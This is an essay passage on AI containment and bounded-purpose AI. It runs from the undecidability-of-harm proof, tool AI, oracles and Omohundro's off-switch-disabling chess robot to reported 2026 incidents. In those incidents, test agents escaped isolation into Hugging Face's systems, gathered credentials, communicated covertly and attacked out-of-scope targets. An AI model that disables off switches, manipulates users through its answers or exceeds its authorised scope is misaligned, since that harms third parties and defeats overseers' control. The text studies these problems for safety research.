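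Containment in the 2016 version requires more than limiting what a program can reach. A machine is containable if some strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict that it will harm people, and lets it act otherwise. Such a strategy needs a procedure, Harm(R, D), that correctly determines, for any program R and any input D, whether running R on D will harm anyone.

The proof that no such procedure exists starts from the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing and the logician Alonzo Church showed in 1936 that no general procedure can answer this question for every program and input. If one could, a programmer could write a program that applies the procedure to its own code and then does the opposite of the answer. The program would run forever if the answer was "stops" and stop if the answer was "runs forever",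 so either answer would be wrong.

Alfonseca and colleagues showed that predicting harm would solve the halting problem:

1. Assume that Harm always gives the right answer in a finite time.
2. Take any program T and input I, where T only calculates and so cannot hurt anyone by itself.
3. Write a new program that runs T on I and, if T ever finishes, does something harmful.
4. The new program harms someone exactly when T stops, so applying Harm to it reveals whether T stops.
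5. This would work for every T and I, which Turing and Church showed to be impossible. Harm therefore cannot exist.

For example, T could search for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two prime numbers, and stop if it finds one. Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, is that no such number exists. Harm could not predict whether the combined program will do harm without settling the conjecture.

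### What the theorem leaves possible

The proof is sound, but it rules out only a procedure that gives the right answer for every program. People may still be able to prove that a particular program is harmless, and they can choose to build programs for which such a proof is possible.

Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledged that engineers can prove useful properties of highly restricted classes of program through formal verification, as in train scheduling. They thought verification could not help with superintelligence, because such a machine would have powerful sensors and take the state of the world as its input. They argued that people would need this breadth for problems such as epidemics and climate change. That is a reasonable prediction about what people will want to build, but the theorem does not establish it. Verification might become feasible if people accepted a narrower machine,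 so task restriction might have a use that its early designers did not discuss.

Alfonseca and colleagues also compared containment to a puzzle about very small abstract computers, called busy beavers. In 2016, people believed that about 40 machines with five working states would run forever, but nobody had proved it. The researchers reasoned that a superintelligence must be harder to analyse than these. In 2024, however, an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled all the remaining five-state cases with a computer-checked proof. This solved the problem for one limited class of machines, though the general problem is still undecidable. The 2024 proof offers little reassurance about a machine with billions of parts, where the practical difficulty of checking may matter more than the theorem.

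An operator can also refuse to run a program without knowing whether it is harmful. Suppose a checker has only two answers, "proved harmless" and "not proved", and the operator runs only the programs that receive the first answer. The checker would answer "not proved" for the Goldbach program, so the operator would not run it. Some harmless programs would never run, so this strategy does not meet Alfonseca and colleagues' definition, which requires allowing every harmless program. But it could prevent harm if the checker's proofs were correct and its description of harm was complete. An operator who ran no programs would be safe from the machine but get no use from it, so the strategy's value depends on how many useful programs the checker could prove harmless.

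A reference monitor checks each access when a program attempts it, so it does not need to predict what the program will do. If the combined program in the proof has no permission to carry out the harmful operation, it cannot do harm that way whether or not T stops. Withholding the permission therefore does not require solving the halting problem.

Their use of Rice's theorem, another result from computability theory, is weaker. They say it shows that every property some programs have and others lack is undecidable. This is too broad, since anyone can find out whether a program contains more than a thousand instructions by counting them. The theorem covers only properties of what a program computes, and whether a program harms people can also depend on what the computer is connected to.

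Researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge responded soon after the journal published the paper. In *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), they wrote that its argument "does not preclude practical work on the foundations of safety" in future AI systems.

Deciding which permissions are safe to give remains difficult. The proof treats harm as a single labelled operation that a monitor could block, but most real harm is not labelled in this way. The same permission to send messages to an operator allows a program to send a harmless message or one that may persuade him to do something disastrous. Alfonseca and colleagues cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that even minimal communication with a superintelligence cannot be guaranteed safe, which would apply to an oracle that only answers questions.

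## Later arguments about AI with a limited purpose

Alfonseca and colleagues thought engineers could verify a sufficiently narrow program but doubted that people would be satisfied with one. Other writers have argued that even very capable machines could have limited purposes. Samuel and the designers of the Logic Theorist limited their programs to one task for practical reasons, whereas these later writers treated a limited purpose as a way of making AI safer.

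The case for relying on such a limit consists of five claims:

1. A very capable AI system can have a bounded purpose, such as answering questions or finishing one job in a set time.
2. A bounded purpose gives the system no reason to act beyond it.
3. Without such a reason, the system will not act beyond its purpose.
4. A system that stays within its purpose will not do serious harm.
5. People will be content to use systems like this.

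### Oracles, tools and services

The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed oracles, AI systems that only answer questions, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. An oracle's makers could contain it and also try to give it modest goals, such as answering correctly while affecting the world as little as possible. Bostrom thought an oracle would be easier to contain than a machine that carries out commands, but he did not call it safe.

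Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for "tool AI" in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, which studied the dangers of advanced AI. One of his examples, reprinted in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was Google Maps, which he considered far more intelligent than himself at planning routes. According to the definitions quoted in *Tools versus agents*, a tool and an agent both begin by calculating which action would maximise some quantity. The tool then shows a person that action, its likely effects and some alternatives, while the agent carries the action out.

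Karnofsky thought people could easily set up all the software he knew of as tools. IBM's Watson, which answered aloud on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could just as easily display its best candidate answers with a score for each. He distinguished his proposal, a form of human approval, from locking a hostile machine in a box, because a tool would not be trying to get anything done.

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler objected that studies of very advanced AI usually assume a single rational agent maximising some measure of value, an idea that began as an idealised model of human decision-making. He instead described a large collection of separate AI services. One might translate documents, another might design circuits, and a third might test the designs. Together they could do whatever people wanted from a general AI, including improving AI, without any one of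 them having a goal that covered everything.

### Omohundro's chess robot

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro had already disputed the idea that a machine with a harmless purpose will be harmless. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will share certain tendencies, which he called drives, unless their designers explicitly counteract them. These drives include improving themselves, protecting themselves and acquiring resources. He gave the example of a chess-playing robot that, without special precautions, would resist being turned off.

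Suppose the robot wins 90 per cent of the games it finishes, and there is a 10 per cent chance that its owner will turn it off during a game, which counts as not winning.

| Choice | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Leave the off switch alone | 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% |
| Disable the off switch | 90% |

A robot that always picks the action with the best chance of winning will disable its off switch, even if it has no wish to survive. It would do the same if its job were making tea and it chose actions in the same way. Omohundro's drives are what Samuel called subsidiary intentions, so Samuel's reply to Wiener does not rule them out.

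The same reasoning applies to resources. Marvin Minsky speculated that a machine trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics, might use up the Earth to build computers for the task. The Logic Theorist was also built to prove theorems, and more memory would have helped it too.

Omohundro wrote only about sufficiently advanced systems, but Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a critical blog post, takes him to be describing AI systems of the kind that already exist. On that reading he was plainly wrong about the ordinary chess programs of 2008, which did nothing about their off switches. Ordinary chess programs lack all three things a machine needs to make the comparison in the table: a description of the world that includes the switch, an action that affects the switch, and a way of choosing that takes the effect into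 account.

Some purposes avoid the problem. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives the examples of using as few resources as possible and being as unintelligent as possible. Neither is much use by itself, so a designer would have to combine it with a job worth doing.

Bostrom showed that setting a fixed quantity for a machine to produce may not be enough to limit what it does. Suppose a machine has to make exactly one million paper clips. After making them, it can never be certain that it counted correctly. If building a larger computer to check the count raises its confidence from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent, and nothing in its purpose counts against doing so, it will build the computer. The designer could fix this case by telling the machine to stop once it is 99 per cent sure. The Logic Theorist's rule for giving up was a crude version of such a rule.

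Drexler replies that bounded services do not need drives like those Omohundro described. Developers might give a translation service ten seconds and a fixed amount of memory for each page, and score it only on the translation. Nothing that happened after the ten seconds would affect the score, and tampering with the off switch would leave less time for translating. The comparison in the table then favours leaving the switch alone.

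This answer is good for short jobs but weaker for a service that manages a company's purchasing for a year. Such a service would have to deal with budgets, passwords and people who might cancel it, all of which affect whether it succeeds. People could also connect several bounded services so that one makes plans, another carries them out and a third corrects mistakes, and the combination might behave like an agent. Drexler did not deny that people could build agents, but he thought they could get most of what they wanted without them.

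### Would people keep to tools?

Karnofsky's distinction works only if calculating an action is harmless until somebody carries it out. Bostrom doubted that this holds for very capable software. To search well for a solution, the software has to decide what data to collect and how to use the available computing power. If it can act on those decisions, it could try to obtain more computing power or prevent an interruption before showing anybody an answer.

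He also described an experiment in which an automatic search was supposed to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. It succeeded by arranging the circuit as a radio receiver that picked up signals from nearby computers. The search could only change connections on a circuit board, and its goal had nothing to do with radio. But the board could act as a receiver, a possibility the experimenters had not included in their description of the problem.

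Even if a tool is safe, people may prefer an agent. Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents will be more commercially valuable and more intelligent, because they can choose which data to collect and which calculations to run. If a share-trading program waits ten seconds for a person to approve its recommendation, a rival's program can trade in the meantime. Air defence officers faced similar pressure when missiles left them less time to check a warning.

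Speed is not always decisive. A hospital may accept a slower system to keep relying on a doctor's judgement, as Wiener recommended, and a law can require every competitor to wait. But the safety of a tool then depends partly on whether people restrain themselves or one another, which its designer does not control.

### When people act on the answers

*Tools versus agents* gives the example of a system asked to prevent human suffering. The system finds two plans, one to kill everyone and one to cure all diseases and make everybody young. An agent might carry out the first plan, whereas a tool would show both to a person, who would reject the first. This human review is the main attraction of using a tool instead of an agent.

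Real plans are not labelled so clearly. A driver can check a suggested route in a few seconds, but a plan for curing a disease might have thousands of steps, with effects on farming, employment and politics. A useful summary has to include the effects people care about, so the system needs some account of what those are. Neisser had pointed to the same gap in 1963. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute, in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, treated Karnofsky's tool as a "non-self-modifying planning Oracle".

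An oracle may also have a reason to influence the world through its answers. Gwern points out that changing the world can make questions about it easier to answer, and that an oracle might manipulate its users into asking easy questions. For example, suppose an oracle earns a point for each correct prediction, and a regulator publishes the oracle's forecast of whether a bank will fail. A forecast of failure could lead depositors to withdraw their money, causing the bank to fail and earning the oracle a point.

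| Published prediction | What depositors do | Chance that the prediction is correct |
|---|---|---|
| The bank will survive | Leave their money in | 90% |
| The bank will fail | Withdraw their money | 99% |

The second prediction scores better because it causes the failure. The oracle has answered truthfully and has not left its box. This can happen only if the system takes the effect of its own answers into account, which designers may be able to prevent. The Oxford researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed scoring an oracle only when nobody reads its answer, so that influencing people cannot raise its score.

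Operators can also accept only yes-or-no answers, or compare the answers of several oracles built separately. In mathematics they can ask for a formal proof and have a simple program check every line, which makes the oracle's honesty much less important. This kind of check works for few questions about banks or wars.

None of these precautions prevents people from misusing a correct answer, a danger that Bostrom and Gwern both mention. An oracle that designs weapons on request is still acting within its purpose. Good's condition that an ultraintelligent machine be docile would not prevent such misuse either, because a docile machine might help anyone who asked.

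### Russell's return to Wiener

The Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell revived Wiener's argument about purposes in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, quoting Wiener's advice to be sure that the purpose put into a machine is the one people really desire. Russell called the problem of giving a machine the wrong purpose the King Midas problem, after the king who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. He thought it affected the standard way of building AI, in which people give a machine a fixed objective to pursue as well as it can. Wiener's bottle factory works this way, and so did Samuel's checkers program.

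Russell did not think a small task solved the problem. A robot sent to fetch coffee has a reason to disable its off switch, because it cannot fetch the coffee if it is turned off. He also used the example of programs that choose items for social media feeds. Such a program can only show items, and its objective may be only to get more clicks. But people with predictable tastes are easier to please, so the program may learn to show items that make people's tastes more predictable. It is hard to establish how often this happens, because a feed that follows a person's changing opinions looks much like one that changes them. If Russell is right, a program with one harmless-looking operation can still affect people in ways its designers did not intend.

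His remedy was to leave the machine uncertain about what people want and let it learn from their behaviour. With three colleagues, he showed in a 2016 paper called *The Off-Switch Game* why this could give a machine a reason to let people stop it. Let U be the value to a person of some action the machine is considering. The machine does not know U, and it has three choices:

- Act at once, with an expected value of E[U].
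- Turn itself off, with a value of 0.
- Propose the action and let the person decide. If the person allows it only when U is positive, the expected value is E[max(U, 0)].

The third choice is never worse than the others, because max(U, 0) is never less than U or 0. If U has a 60 per cent chance of being +10 and a 40 per cent chance of being −10, acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, while asking is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6.

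The advantage of asking depends on the machine's uncertainty and on the person's judgement. A machine that is certain of U gains nothing by asking. If the person makes the wrong decision 40 per cent of the time, asking is worth 0.36 × 10 − 0.16 × 10 = 2, the same as acting at once. If the person were wrong more often, the machine would do better not to ask.

Russell wanted to leave a machine's purpose open because people cannot fully state what they want. This is almost the opposite of Samuel's fixed term for piece advantage. Russell's machine would learn about people's preferences and remain open to correction, but it would not choose its own measure of success, which Eurisko reportedly could do in part.

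### Agents outside their assigned tasks in 2026

The arguments about drives and purposes were mostly theoretical until companies began building agents that could write programs, run them and use other computers for hours at a time. Several cases in 2026 provide more direct evidence.

In July, agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI got past the controls isolating them from the internet and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) records that agents took unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs of a test. In October, agents tested by the company Trajectory Labs tried to break into the website of the research organisation Epoch AI, according to Geekweek's *Niewinny asystent?* (2026).

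| Case | Assigned task | Test conditions | What may have encouraged the agents to go further |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Exploit a weakness in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden answer | Reduced safeguards; internet access supposed to be off | Some tasks may have had no solution |
| UK test runs | Attack a simulated network to find protected data | Internet access on; the developers' cyber misuse filters off | No instructions on how to use the internet; in some runs, a faulty prompt suggested there was no permitted solution |
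| Epoch AI | Obtain official answers to mathematics problems that did not exist | The model provider's built-in safeguards on | Repeated instructions never to give up |

Each task had a narrow purpose, and the agents went beyond it largely to complete the task. AISI gives this as the fundamental reason for what happened in its runs. OpenAI similarly said its models had acted "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). These cases are good evidence against the claim that a system with a bounded purpose has no reason to act beyond it.

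Harder tasks seem to have made the problem worse. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed on an unauthorised message board. Many agents already had the hidden answer but continued because they wrongly concluded that the scoring program also checked how they had found it.

In July, Fortune suggested that the models might not have considered their actions cheating. OpenAI's later investigation makes that harder to believe of every model, because it quotes one agent's written reasoning that the access was "arguably unauthorized" and might be outside the intended scope, and that agent continued anyway. AISI was less certain about its own runs, because it could not tell when the agents had recognized that they were dealing with real people rather than a simulation.

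OpenAI also found agents that had stopped working on their own tasks and were gathering access and credentials that might be useful to the group. This closely resembles the resource acquisition that Omohundro predicted. But OpenAI found that earlier training had reinforced attempts to probe computer systems, so the agents may have been repeating behavior that had been rewarded. AISI also reports that no agent in its runs tried to break out of its isolated test environment or attack the Institute's own systems, though a general drive to gain resources might have led them to do so.

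In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) calls such cases "genie behavior". Samuel had assured readers in 1960 that a machine is not a genie, meaning that it has no will. The agents did not need a will to go wrong, because they did so while pursuing tasks that people had given them.

### Would clearer instructions be enough?

OpenAI notes that the prompt given to the agents in the British runs named the networks they could attack and several systems they could not, but did not explain how they could use the internet. AISI thought that "clearer instruction might have clarified the scope of the evaluation", as quoted in *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

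Later tests suggest that clear instructions help less than one might hope. The Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in entirely simulated settings, without OpenAI's standard safeguards. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, the model completed an unsanctioned attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, against 6.3 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In some tests it attacked simulated targets even when told explicitly that anything not listed was out of scope. The Institute cautioned that the model may have recognised the simulation, but still counted these attacks as a failure to follow instructions.

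OpenAI reported a much better result from its own test, which it based on the Hugging Face case. GPT-6 Astra never went beyond the authorised target, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards that ordinary users get, did so 48 per cent of the time. The two sets of results do not conflict, because the tests were different, but they show that an agent's perfect score on one test of keeping to its task is weak evidence of how it will do on another.

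An improvement in one model may not carry over to the next either. In September OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests showed that it tended to exceed its authorised scope without checking back, according to a Wall Street Journal article cited in Rai's (2026) *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. OpenAI had designed the model to handle more complex tasks with less human help. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model had become better at finishing difficult tasks without giving up early, and that OpenAI's head of safety systems found it hard to balance this persistence against staying within permitted limits.

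OpenAI had described the same difficulty in July, in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). A model that keeps working on a hard problem is more useful, but it has more opportunities to do something unwanted. During limited use inside the company, one such model failed in ways that earlier tests had not revealed, and OpenAI suspended access until it had added monitoring and new tests. This supports part of Gwern's argument, because customers pay for agents that overcome obstacles, and a permission limit is one kind of obstacle.

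### Noticing in time

In November 2026, Russell called the Hugging Face case a "significant loss of control", according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. OpenAI regained control, but slowly. The agents were in Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July, and the alert that led OpenAI to discover this came on 19 July. An internal team had seen some of the agents' unauthorised communication and internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related problem in early July did not know how significant it was. OpenAI was able to stop its agents throughout, but Wiener had warned that this ability is not enough if nobody knows when to use it.

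AISI ended all its runs within an hour of its alert on 28 July, although the unsanctioned actions had begun on 25 July. It found no resulting harm, partly because a person reviewing a software project refused to accept malicious code from an agent. That reviewer was not part of the test or of AISI's safeguards.

These cases provide little evidence of how often agents exceed their tasks in ordinary use. The behaviour also varied widely by model in AISI's runs. AISI's figures imply that it occurred in nine of 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5, one of 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol and none of the 44 with five other models. Agents in both the OpenAI and AISI tests were asked to attack something, so they were already using the skills that caused the trouble. Trajectory Labs attributed the October case to Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI did not independently confirm which models took part.

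The cases are also not a direct test of oracles or Karnofsky's tools, because these agents could act without anyone's approval. A system that could only display a proposed attack would not have entered Hugging Face's systems unless a person had carried it out.

### Why a 1950s program could not have done the same

The Logic Theorist was also given at least one test theorem that its methods could not prove. But even if it had been connected to a modern network, it would have had no operation for sending a message and no way to represent another machine.

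Samuel's checkers program could learn, but it evaluated only board positions, so it could never have compared the value of a move with the value of disabling its off switch. Making it much better at searching would have improved its play without giving it any new kind of action.

The agents of 2026 had narrow assignments, but they could write and run their own programs. Restricting them to permitted operations therefore ruled out very little, as in Newell, Shaw and Simon's example of GPS writing a program. Training had also given the agents broad knowledge of software, organisations and people, so they could find uses for those operations that their testers had not considered.

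In the 2026 tests, people restricted the goal but little else, and relied on containment or instructions to limit the rest. AISI has since decided that testers must justify internet access, in keeping with the principle of least privilege, and OpenAI is restricting it too.

The source of an agent's behaviour is also harder to find than it was in Samuel's program. On 18 November 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written, but never run, programs to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The company suspected that training meant to make its models resist malicious instructions was the cause, but said it was "uncertain".
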